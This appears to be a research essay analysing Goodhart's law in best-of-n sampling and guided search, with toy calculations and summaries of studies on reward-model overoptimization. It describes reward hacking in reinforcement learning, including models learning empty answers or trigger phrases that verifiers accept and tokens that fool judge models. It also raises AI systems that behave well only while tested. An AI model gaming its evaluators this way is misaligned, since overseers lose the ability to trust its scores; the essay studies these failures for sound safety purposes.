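*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives an example of a blind sampler finding an exploit by chance. The metric is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, with all values equally likely. True quality equals the metric, except that an option scoring 1,000 has a quality of 0. The correlation between the two is about 0.994, which is very high by ordinary standards, but anyone who draws enough options and keeps the one with the highest score will end up with an option of quality 0.

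Garrabrant counts this kind of failure as extremal, and I think he's right that calling it adversarial would be a stretch. The sampler used no earlier scores, and nobody planted the bad option. A reader's comment under the same post argues that it is adversarial, because picking the best of n is already a crude form of evolution. I agree that it is, but it lasts only one generation, so the sampler can't build a second exploit from the first.

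### A test set that never changes

Suppose the firm wants a program that sorts customers' emails, and scores every version on the same 500 emails. By chance, most of those that mention Tuesday are about refunds. A hill climber that tries one new rule at a time will eventually try "Tuesday means refund" and keep it because it raises the score.

As in Hu and Tang's loops, the error arose by chance, recurs at every scoring, and would disappear with a fresh dataset. Whether it counts as random or fixed therefore depends on whether one plans to repeat only the scoring or also the data collection.

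Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, and it doesn't fit neatly into any one category of the taxonomy. Garrabrant classifies many cases of it as extremal. Gao and colleagues call it a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. It could equally be called regressional, since the error comes from sampling luck. The two questions at least let us describe it as a guided search with an error that stays fixed for as long as the test set is in use.

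Computer scientists have studied the same situation from the analyst's side, in a field called adaptive data analysis. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that reusing a holdout set (data kept aside for checking) easily leads to overfitting to the holdout itself if each analysis depends on earlier results. The standard theory has to cover "possibly adversarial" analysts, who use everything they have learned from the data in the most misleading way possible. Here "adversarial" has yet another meaning. It describes a worst case, in which the analyst needn't have any goal beyond making the theory's guarantee fail.

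*Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) objects that typical analysts aren't adversarial, and it proposes a scale for how much past results influence an analyst. In one version, an analyst's memory of past results fades by a factor λ at each step. At λ = 0, past results have virtually no influence on the next analysis, and at λ = 1, the analyst can use all of them in any way. Some common algorithms fall in between. Guidance is therefore a matter of degree, from "blind" at λ = 0 to "guided" at λ = 1.

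Real analysts may be less adversarial than one would fear. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which participants repeatedly checked their progress against a public ranking, and a separate test set, used only once, determined the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is reassuring about people in competitions, but I wouldn't rely on it for a program that can try a million versions overnight.

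### A generator that shares the judge's errors

Now suppose the firm replaces clicks with a judge model, which overrates ads with an urgent tone. It buys a text generator whose maker trained it on this judge's ratings, draws 100 texts and keeps the one the judge rates highest. The firm selects by rating alone and doesn't try to exploit the judge's error. But half of the generator's texts are urgent, whereas an ordinary generator might write one urgent text in fifty.

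If the maker used reinforcement learning against the judge, a guided search took place before the firm bought the generator. The usual measures of optimization pressure, n = 100 and the KL divergence, omit that search because both use the purchased generator as their baseline. There may also have been no search, since two models trained on the same flawed human ratings can acquire the same bias toward urgency without either ever scoring the other.

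Gupta and Joshi discuss an extreme case in which a model's own majority answer serves as the answer key. Errors that an independent check would expose then become systematic by construction. In one study, the majority was wrong on 26% of the problems in one maths test and 73% in a harder one. A judge may also be fooled by text like its own. Researchers searched the text that judge models tend to write for tokens (words or fragments of words) that make the judges accept wrong answers. Under the most favourable conditions, these tokens raised the false acceptance rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The rate was lower in more realistic versions, at most 23% for some families of judges. A generator that writes like its judge could plausibly produce such tokens unprompted, though the study didn't test that.

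*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two rival accounts of where exploits in RLVR come from. One is that the model inherits them from its earlier training, and the other is that reinforcement learning amplifies them. Both can be true. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, six models first learned from worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained exploits. Two of the six began exploiting the verifier within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Reinforcement learning had amplified a slight tendency to exploit that these two models inherited from the examples.

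### A supplier who knows the metric

The agency differs from all of these because it can use knowledge in place of feedback. The first text it sends the firm can be an exploit, with no rounds of testing. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest in *Embedded Agency* that the four variants tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power, with the adversarial one last. This order makes sense for adversaries that emerge from one's own search, but not for an outside supplier, who can do the damage even when the firm receives only one option (n = 1).

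An agent also reacts. Garrabrant suggests keeping the metric secret from people who might game it. This may work against an agency, but it doesn't work against a hill climber, which needs only the scores. However, a hill climber won't hold back during testing. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating anything, so a metric can look sound on past data.

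A search with no goals can end in the strict case if the space of options is rich enough, because some of the options will themselves implement adversarial strategies. This hardly matters for ad texts, but it could matter a great deal if the options are AI systems, since one that behaves well only while being tested would score as well as one that always behaves well.

### Objections to the taxonomy

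The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law. If someone picks basketball players by height, and taller players are better on average across the whole range, the tallest candidate still probably won't be the best player. But height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse at the top of the range, so selection hasn't made the correlation between height and skill collapse.

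The history supports this objection. Garrabrant calls the adversarial variant the primary mechanism behind the original law, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed". Goodhart's later work also concerns agents. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites an analysis by Goodhart and Hennessy in which a machine-learning model evaluates an agent's actions.

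The best reply to the objection comes from heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the correlation between metric and goal among the top scorers can turn negative. A measure that tends to rank the top-scoring options backwards is no longer a good measure on any reading, and this can happen under the regressional formula, M = G + error, with no agent involved. So the objection holds for normally distributed errors but fails when the errors have heavy enough tails. The objection also makes little practical difference to a firm that has budgeted for a click rate of 5.2%.

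The same post calls the term "adversarial" too broad. It would separate, for example, incentives that encourage the wrong behavior from reports that somebody has corrupted. In one case it quotes, a program learning to cross a room was often penalized and rarely rewarded, and it learned to walk out of bounds immediately because that ended the episode without a penalty. This has little in common with executives who inflate earnings reports to collect a bonus.

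Manheim replied in the comments that he and Garrabrant had themselves said the category needed more work. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, had already divided multi-agent failures into five kinds, ranging from accidents and poor coordination to feeding another agent false inputs or hijacking its goal. More usefully, he proposed in his reply that every multi-agent failure is a single-agent failure brought about by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, "adversarial" refers to who caused a failure and the other three labels refer to how it works, so we should expect "adversarial" to overlap with the others.

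Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, defines the Goodhart variants without reference to an agent. Every Goodhart failure is a mistake about which variables affect which, about the form of the relationship, or about the random part. The adversarial variant becomes a special case of the environment changing between the time one learns about it and the time one acts. That gives all four variants a common vocabulary, but it hides a difference that matters to the firm. Shoppers' tastes may change from one year to the next, but not in response to the firm's choice of metric, whereas the agency will read any new metric and start gaming it.

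## Blind sampling when the metric has fixed errors

A firm that only draws texts at random can also end up with an exploit, even though it isn't exploiting the click rate on purpose as an agency does. The chance of this rises with the number of texts it draws. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the metric measures it exactly, except that one option in 10,000 is an exploit with a score of 8 and a true quality of −2. An ordinary option has practically no chance of scoring 8 or higher, so the firm selects an exploit whenever it draws one.

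The chance of drawing at least one exploit in n draws is 1 − 0.9999^n. If none turns up, the winner is the best of n honest options, which averages 3.24 for n = 1,000. The winner's expected quality at n = 1,000 is therefore

0.905 · 3.24 − 0.095 · 2 = 2.74.

The gap is 10 when an exploit wins and zero otherwise, so the expected gap is ten times the chance of an exploit.

| n | Chance of an exploit | Winner's expected quality | Expected gap |
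|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.7 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.15 | 6.3 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | −2 | 10 |

Expected quality peaks at about 2.8, near n = 600. At that point, drawing 1% more options improves the best option that isn't an exploit by about 0.003 on average, and the extra risk of selecting an exploit lowers expected quality by about the same amount. Beyond the peak, the extra risk outweighs the improvement, even though the procedure doesn't search for errors.

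The firm would get little warning of exploits, because the correlation between score and quality is about 0.995 over everything the generator writes. If the firm tracked the sales of 500 random texts for a year, it would have a 5% chance of finding at least one exploit. Heavy-tailed random error can also lead the firm to select a worthless text, but scoring that text again would reveal the error, whereas an exploit would score 8 again.

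The gap also becomes almost ten times as large from n = 100 to n = 1,000, while a gap caused by normally distributed luck becomes only 1.3 times as large. So fast growth with n doesn't prove that anyone guided the search. In this example the gap levels off at 10, because every exploit has the same error.

### A generator that writes more exploits

The rate of one exploit in 10,000 depends on the generator as well as the metric. In the earlier example of a judge that overrates urgent ads, the generator trained on that judge's ratings wrote urgent texts 25 times as often as an ordinary generator. If exploits become 25 times as common here, one option in 400 is an exploit, and expected quality peaks at only 1.8, near n = 40. With one exploit in 100, it peaks at 1.2, at n = 13.

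If a firm that had settled on n = 600 with its old generator switched to the one with an exploit in every 400 texts, its average text would be almost exactly as good as before, but its average winner would drop from 2.8 to −0.9.

### When wrong answers vary more than right ones

Quality can also fall even when no option is as extreme as these exploits. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) consider problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

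Suppose right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.25. With few draws, the higher average favours the right answers. With many draws the spread matters more, because the highest of n draws lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. The two maxima meet when

1 + √(2 ln n) = 1.25 · √(2 ln n),

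which gives √(2 ln n) = 4, or n = e^8, about 3,000. The general formula is

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers.

Small changes in the spread move this point greatly. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the maxima meet at n = 7, and if it is 1.2, they meet at about 270,000. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is only a rough guide. The approximation √(2 ln n) is too high, and with more exact averages, the maxima in the first example meet at nearly 20,000 answers of each kind.

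In their analysis, two draws do better than one if a random right answer outscores a random wrong answer more than half the time. At very large n, the outcome depends only on whether right or wrong answers have the heavier upper tail of scores. As n grows, success can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall steadily, or fall and then recover. In the last case, someone who stopped after seeing a decline at n = 5 would miss the benefit of a larger n.

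Even when an imperfect metric eventually selects right answers as n grows, the chance of failure shrinks more slowly than it would with a perfect checker. If scores are normally distributed, it shrinks roughly as a power of n instead of exponentially.

### The worst case for a given average error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a metric's average error guarantees rather little about how large an n is safe. They write ε² for the metric's average squared error over everything the generator produces. In the exploit example, one option in 10,000 has an error of 10, so ε² = 100/10,000 = 0.01.

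The bound follows from how much best-of-n can favour any one option. It returns an option at most n times as often as a single draw would. Let w be this ratio for each option. Over the generator's draws w averages 1, and since w never exceeds n, w² averages at most n. The winner's expected error is the average of w times the error, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most

√(average of w² · average squared error) ≤ √(n · ε²).

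In the full bound on the loss from best-of-n, this term grows with n. A second term shrinks roughly in proportion to C/n, where C measures how rarely the generator produces options as good as those the chooser hopes to match. If the chooser hopes to match a random option from the generator's top 1%, C is 100.

As n rises from 100 to 10,000, the worst case (√n) grows from 10 to 100, while the effect of luck (√(2 ln n)) grows only from 3.0 to 4.3.

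Huang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any n, some combination of generator, metric and goal makes best-of-n lose about √(n · ε²), up to logarithmic factors. The proof relies on responses so rare that they appear only when n is fairly large.

For a given n and average error, the most harmful metric has an error of ε√n on about one option in n. With ε² = 0.01 and n = 10,000, this is the exploit example, which has an error of 10 on one option in 10,000. Its expected gap of 6.3 is not far below the bound of 10. At n = 100 the worst metric is a different one, with an error of 1 on one option in 100, and its gap can never exceed 1 however many options the firm draws. The √n curve therefore combines the worst cases of many different metrics, and no single metric has to follow it. True rewards in Huang and colleagues' model lie between zero and a maximum, so the actual loss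 has a ceiling. Their statement that the growing term leads to "arbitrarily large regret" is therefore true only of the bound.

As n increases, one term falls and the other rises, so the best n lies in between. Even at that n, the guaranteed loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. No choice of n closes this gap in the worst case, but a more cautious selection rule from the same paper does. The gap disappears when answers are simply right or wrong, because a well-chosen n then makes best-of-n nearly optimal.

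### Counting wins instead of rewards

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by changing how they measure both error and success. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the winner. They therefore measure error as the share of random pairs that the metric puts in the wrong order, counting ties as half. They measure success by the win rate, the chance that the winner is truly better than a single random draw.

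On these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible method. Rare responses like those behind the earlier lower bound hardly affect the win rate, because an option at the 99th percentile beats 99% of draws. Missing a rare and far better option therefore lowers the win rate by at most one percentage point.

Too large an n still does harm, and the new bound reflects this with a term proportional to n times the pairwise error. In the exploit example, the metric misorders only about one pair in 5,000, but the winner's win rate falls from 98% at n = 100 to 91% at n = 1,000, 38% at n = 10,000 and 2% at n = 100,000. The win rate peaks near n = 100, while expected quality peaks near n = 600. The best of 100 honest options already beats 99% of single draws, so 500 more draws can add at most one percentage point to the win rate, and they raise the chance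 of an exploit from 1% to 6%.

The appropriate measure depends on the goal. Win rate suits chat replies, since the evidence about them is usually people's choices between two replies. It suits the firm less well, because it counts an ad that sells twice as much as another the same as one that sells slightly more. The two measures of error can also give different results. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected reward.

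A simple change to best-of-n provably prevents the decline. The chooser draws any number of options and returns one at random from a fixed top fraction of them. In the exploit example, with a fraction of 1%, the returned option's expected quality stays at about 2.6 even for very large n.

### Early experiments with language models

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test of best-of-n on maths problems. A language model with 6 billion parameters wrote many solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a dataset the paper introduced, and a verifier of the same size ranked them. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. The paper attributes the fall to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". These solutions are a weak case of "adversarial" in the wide sense, because the model wrote them without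 seeing the verifier's scores.

The verifier's training may help explain the decline. Cobbe and colleagues trained it on 100 solutions to each training problem and marked a solution correct if its final answer was correct, even when the reasoning was flawed. When the verifier ranks thousands of solutions, it is more likely to encounter types of mistake too rare to have appeared in its training. The verifier also usually started as a copy of the generator, which improved results slightly. This could have given the two models some of the same blind spots, but the experiments didn't test for that.

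Letting several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer helped. With 100 solutions, the best number of voters was three to five, and with 3,200 it was about 30. A single exploit can't win such a vote unless other highly ranked solutions reach the same wrong answer.

The decline depends heavily on how good the metric is. Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 answers to each question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and used four reward models to select among them. On GSM8K, selecting with the smallest reward model made accuracy 5.6% lower than with a single draw, while the three larger ones raised it by 4%, 12% and 13%. On MATH, a set of harder problems, accuracy with the smallest reward model was about 3% higher than with a single draw, though this was within the margin of error. These figures compare only n = 8,192 with n = 1, so accuracy may have been higher at an intermediate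 n.

### A gold model in place of people

Tracing the whole curve takes so many judgments of true quality that collecting them from people would be expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Best-of-n selected answers by a smaller model's score (M), and the gold model's score served as true quality (G).

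If d is the square root of the KL divergence and a single draw has a gold score of zero on average, the rise and fall in quality followed the law

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and then tested it on new data up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data already in hand.

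By this law, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For best-of-n, the divergence is roughly ln n − 1, so the score declines extremely slowly as n grows. If the score peaks at 4 nats (about n = 150), the winner remains better than a random draw until n reaches about 24 million. In the exploit example, the winner becomes worse than a random draw by about n = 11,000.

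One likely reason for the difference is that Gao and colleagues' curves average over many prompts and over errors of many sizes. Curves for single prompts were much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the winner at n = 10 was "A sponge". From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it was an answer about a tornado, which scored much higher with the smaller model and much lower with the gold model. At n = 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which scored slightly higher than the sponge with the gold model.

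The gold model has fixed errors of its own, and an experiment that treats its scores as the truth can't detect them. The paper gives this as its main limitation. It also warns that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a small model may match a gold model's scores more closely than it would match people's judgments.

### Splitting the gap in two

The law also suggests a way to divide the gap. The smaller model's score rose roughly in proportion to d. Calling its slope s gives

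gap = (s − α)d + βd².

Gao and colleagues interpret the first part, the shortfall of α from s, as regressional Goodhart. This makes sense mathematically, since d is roughly √(ln n) and the gap from normally distributed luck grows at the same rate. The second part, βd², grows roughly as ln n and produces the fall in quality, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart.

The split is only approximate. A straight line did not fit the smaller model's scores well, and the team says that causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in these data. A reward model's errors are also fixed, including those the team calls regressional. These errors can act like random noise if they are unrelated to quality, but scoring the answers again wouldn't remove them.

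With larger reward models, β was smaller and the peak gold score was higher. The generator's size mattered much less. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with, but for both generators the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap was about the same size.

### Robots with faulty simulators

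Gao and colleagues had to infer what kinds of error their reward models made, whereas Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, added known errors to the metric. They used a model that controls a robot arm. Given a camera image and an instruction such as putting an apple on a plate, the model proposes n short sequences of movements at each decision. A simulator predicts what each sequence would do over the next five control steps, and the robot carries out the one with the best predicted score, which weights safety and progress on the task equally. The robot itself was also simulated, but without the added errors.

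In one version of the experiment, Khattar and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. In two others, they introduced a systematic error that made the predicted arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The table shows the results over all 60 task variants, followed by four cases they selected because the problem was strong in them. Safe completion means the robot finished the task without breaking any safety rule.

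| Cases and type of error | n | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60, no added error | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60, three types of error pooled | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Human safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Obstacle avoidance tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda can, position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
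| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

On average, more candidates still helped when the simulator was faulty, but the errors reduced the improvement in safe completion by about half and in safety by four fifths.

The selected cases show that the average hides some large losses, but they should be read with caution because the team picked them after seeing the results, and the figures for the soda can and the banana come from ten runs at each n. With more repetitions, the decline in the human safety tasks persisted (from 77% to 64%), while the decline in obstacle avoidance became weaker. In both groups, the predicted score also fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so neither is a simple case of quality falling as the score rises.

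Obstacle avoidance with position noise fits that description better. As n increased from 30 to 75, the average predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while their score in the accurate simulator fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217. Safe completion fell from 32% to 20%.

### Why position noise is not noise in the score

Random error did the most damage overall. At n = 75, safe completion was 44.5% with position noise, barely above the 43.8% with a single candidate. It was 48.7% when the simulated arm was too weak and 47.8% when it was too responsive. This is consistent with the finding that random error is benign, because that finding applies to noise added to the score, and here the noise enters before Khattar and colleagues' scoring rule turns positions into points.

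One part of the rule gives up to one point for lifting an object. The points rise in proportion to the height gained, up to 5 cm, and the rule deducts nothing if the object sinks. Suppose an object stays where it is, but its predicted final height has random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The action gets no points when the noise is downward and the full point when it is upward by 5 cm or more, which happens 31% of the time. The score is therefore too high by 0.40 points on average, even though the noise in the height averages zero.

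The safety score is also limited to a range from −1 to 0, and a perfectly safe action scores 0. Errors can therefore lower a perfectly safe action's score but not raise it, and they can make an unsafe action look perfectly safe. Because the error depends on the action's quality, a higher score need not mean a better option, even if the original noise was purely random.

Khattar and colleagues also counted how often the robot chose an unsafe action that the simulator had predicted to be safe. For position noise, they went back to saved decisions and chose only among actions with no predicted violation. These mistakes rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of the increase may come from leaving out decisions where no candidate looked safe, since there were 268 of those with 5 candidates and none with 75.

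With systematic errors, the mistakes rose from 17 to 50 when the arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too responsive. The rise is steeper than with noise, as one might expect if more candidates give a consistent error more chances to matter. But these counts come from separate runs with a different selection rule, so the comparison is weak. Filtering out actions with predicted violations would not have prevented any of these mistakes, because the simulator predicted no violation in these cases.

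### Selecting at every step

In the experiments on maths problems, the verifier scored only finished solutions. Some methods also use a verifier while the model is still writing. In step-level beam search, the model writes several possible first steps, a verifier scores them, and the model continues each of the best few in several ways. This repeats until the solutions are complete. The method lies between blind sampling and guided search, since the scores determine which partial solutions the model continues but not how it writes.

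*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with plain sampling on GSM8K and MATH. With one finished solution per problem, beam search was clearly better, by over 20 percentage points in one comparison on GSM8K. In that comparison, plain sampling had overtaken beam search by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, with a different kind of verifier, plain sampling overtook beam search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

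These figures somewhat favour plain sampling because Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of the finished solutions was correct. Someone who wanted a single answer would still have to pick it out of the 32, perhaps with the same flawed verifier.

A second experiment avoids this difficulty because it compares beam search only with itself. The team kept eight beginnings at each step but had the model write more candidates for the verifier to choose from, which is similar to raising n at every step. The share of problems solved did not improve and in some cases fell.

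The main cause was that the verifier discarded promising partial solutions. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, there was a step at which it discarded every partial solution that could still have led to a correct answer. Plain sampling can't fail this way, because it finishes every solution it starts. At 32 solutions, beam search's disadvantage was larger on harder problems, and larger still when the models had trained only on easier ones. On the hardest level of MATH, it grew from 24 to 33 points when that level was left out of the training problems.

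*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related risk, that all the surviving lines of reasoning converge on the same wrong solution because the verifier scores it too highly. Its method accepts each proposed step with a probability that depends on the step's score, instead of always keeping the top-scoring steps, and takes a majority vote over the finished solutions. On five sets of reasoning problems, this method was more accurate on average than beam search and the other methods tested.

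## Why guided search widens the gap faster

An exploit that comes up once in a billion draws poses almost no risk to a firm that draws 10,000 texts by blind sampling, but a guided search may still find it. The argument that guided search widens the gap faster has four premises:

- The error is a stable function of the option.
- Scores reveal which changes raise the error.
- The search can build on partial success.
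- At some point, error becomes easier to raise than true quality.

Without the last premise, a guided search would reach high scores sooner, but those scores would be no more misleading than equally high scores from blind sampling.

### Exploits with many parts

Suppose an exploit needs 20 features, such as a certain opening, a sender's name and a deadline, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing in any text the language model writes. Blind sampling has to produce all 20 in one draw, which happens about once in 10^20 draws. A search that fixes one feature at a time needs about 10 tries for each, or 200 in total. After 200 blind draws, the best text would typically have six of the 20 features.

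The figure of 200 assumes that every additional feature raises the score. If the score rises only when two new features appear together, each pair takes about 100 tries, and all ten pairs take about 1,000. Groups of five take 400,000 tries in total, and groups of ten take 20 billion. If the score doesn't rise until all 20 features are present, guidance doesn't help.

Some exploits are simple. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a case where one prompt revision adopted vocabulary that a judge model scored more highly. The share of answers whose reasoning passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system did not identify defects any more precisely.

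A generator cannot learn even a one-word exploit if it never writes the word during training. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, training with a verifier that accepted any answer containing "python" ruined a Qwen model that had not been trained to follow instructions. A different Qwen model, which had been trained to follow instructions, never wrote the word during the experiment's training. It therefore never received the false reward, and it learned about as well as it did with a sound verifier.

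The team also trained 51 copies of another model, OLMo3-7B, each with a verifier that accepted correct answers and any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. At the start, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of answers. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8%, mostly in answers that were worse than average. Training amplified it until the model did little except repeat its instructions, and its true accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers but appeared in only 5.9% of all answers. It died out during training, and accuracy reached 89%. This is probably because correct answers seldom contained the phrase and were common enough for training to favor them instead.

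Chance also affects whether a run collapses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained a model ten times on the same maths problems with the same judge model. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to return empty answers that the judge accepted. Those runs were locked into this outcome within about 170 steps.

### Finding the right direction

Many metrics respond a little to each of thousands of small changes. Suppose d numbers describe an option, the score is a linear function of them, and every step has the same length. Suppose also that the score is scaled so that a step in the best direction raises it by 1. A step in any other direction then changes the score by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the best one. The squares of these cosines add up to 1 over d perpendicular directions, so the squares average 1/d, and a typical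 random step changes the score by only about 1/√d.

With d = 10,000, a random step moves the score by about 0.01, and the best of 10,000 random steps moves it by 0.039. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard showed in 2016 that the same factor of √d applies to image classifiers. If the boundaries between categories are fairly flat, random noise must be about √d times as large as the most damaging change to alter the classifier's answer.

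Finding the best direction by changing each of the 10,000 numbers in turn takes 10,000 scores, after which every step in that direction gains a full point. A hill climber can instead take random steps and keep those that raise the score. About half of them do, by 0.008 on average, so 10,000 tries add up to a gain of about 40. Blind sampling can't accumulate gains because every draw starts afresh.

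The scores must be precise enough to show such small differences. To tell a click rate of 3.00% from one of 3.01%, the firm would have to show each text to nearly 6 million people just to make the random error as small as the difference. A judge model with only fixed errors would show the difference immediately. Replacing a noisy metric with a noiseless one can therefore make fixed errors easier to exploit.

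The direction of a verifier's errors can also matter more than their frequency. One of Egashira and colleagues' verifiers accepted sums that were slightly too high or too low. Another accepted errors in only one direction, so it made fewer mistakes at the start, but it damaged training more, especially for OLMo. The one-sided margin appears to have pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

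### A thousand lists of random answers

A third calculation shows how much a search can raise measured accuracy using only the scores. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no items and a program submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each list has a true accuracy of 50%, and its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The best list scores about 51.6%.

Now the program reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then lets all 1,000 lists vote on each item. The lists then match the answer key on an average of 50.4% of items. On any one item, the right answer therefore leads by 8 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 32, and wins about 60% of the time. The combined list therefore scores about 60%, but it would still score 50% on new items. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt used this trick in 2015 to show how someone could climb the public ranking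 of a machine-learning competition without learning anything about the task.

The vote does so well because it uses all 1,000 scores. The program checks whether each list scored above or below 50%, and the 1,000 results together determine which of 2^1000 possible combined lists it submits. The highest of N normal draws is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.7 when N = 1,000 and 37 when N = 2^1000. The vote gets 20 standard deviations above 50%, though it doesn't find the best of the 2^1000 lists.

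With k lists, the vote's advantage grows roughly as √k until it nears the maximum, while the best single list's advantage grows only as √(ln k). With 10,000 lists, the vote scores about 79% and the best single list 51.9%. A hill climber that changes one answer at a time and sees exact scores would reach 55% after 1,000 scores and 100% after 10,000, having recovered the whole answer key from the scores.

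With 1,000 lists again, but 100,000 items instead of 10,000, the best single list scores about 50.5% and the vote 53.2%. Both gaps are about a third of what they were, and the vote's gap is still six times as large as the single list's. Guidance explains why the gap grows quickly here, but more items shrink it with or without guidance, because the error came from a limited sample.

This is the central problem of adaptive data analysis, so the formulas for independent candidates don't apply to guided search. The guarantee for adaptive search in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also requires the error estimates to remain valid given all the search's earlier results. The voting program violates this condition because it uses earlier scores to choose which errors to combine.

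The same limit comes up in work on improving prompts. The error bound in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) covers only pairs of prompts fixed in advance, so the search had to be checked separately on held-out tasks. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) freeze the shortlist after the search ends and evaluate it on separate items. Their confidence intervals apply only to that shortlist, not to what the search might have found on another run.

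### Errors that change between scores

If the program had to answer 10,000 new items for every list, the vote would fail and the combined list would score 50% on average. Similarly, luck with one round's viewers doesn't carry over to the next round's ads.

Results from reinforcement learning mostly support this. Egashira's team trained models with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random. The Qwen model reached a final accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier. The difference was larger for OLMo, which reached 87.4% instead of 93.5%, but neither model collapsed.

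Stability is a matter of degree. When the "python" trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. In the Qwen run, accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps.

### The linear objection

Everything described so far that helps a search raise the error would also help it raise true quality. The strongest objection to the claim that guided search is more dangerous is based on this point.

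Suppose quality and error are linear functions of different features of an option, and each has a variance of 1 among the generator's options. A search that follows the steepest rise in score raises both at the same rate, so half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Blind selection gives the same result, since the shrinkage factor is one half. More generally, if the slopes for quality and error have lengths a and b, the steepest path divides its gains in the ratio a² to b², which is also the ratio of the two variances in the shrinkage formula.

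Guided search and blind sampling differ only in speed. Reaching a score ten standard deviations above the average takes about 10^23 blind draws, or ten steps of one standard deviation each in the best direction. Half of the winner's score is real in both cases. The gap therefore grows far faster under guided search if optimization pressure means the number of options scored, but at the same rate under both methods if it means the score reached. Guided search also delivers the real improvement sooner.

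The objection holds only if the generator varies each feature as much as the search can. Suppose the firm's texts vary a lot in quality, with a standard deviation of 1, but are about equally misleading, so the error has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Error then makes up about 1% of a winning score under blind sampling, because the sampler can only choose among the texts the generator produces. An editing program doesn't have that limit. If it can change the misleading features as easily as the others, error makes up half of what it gains on the same metric.

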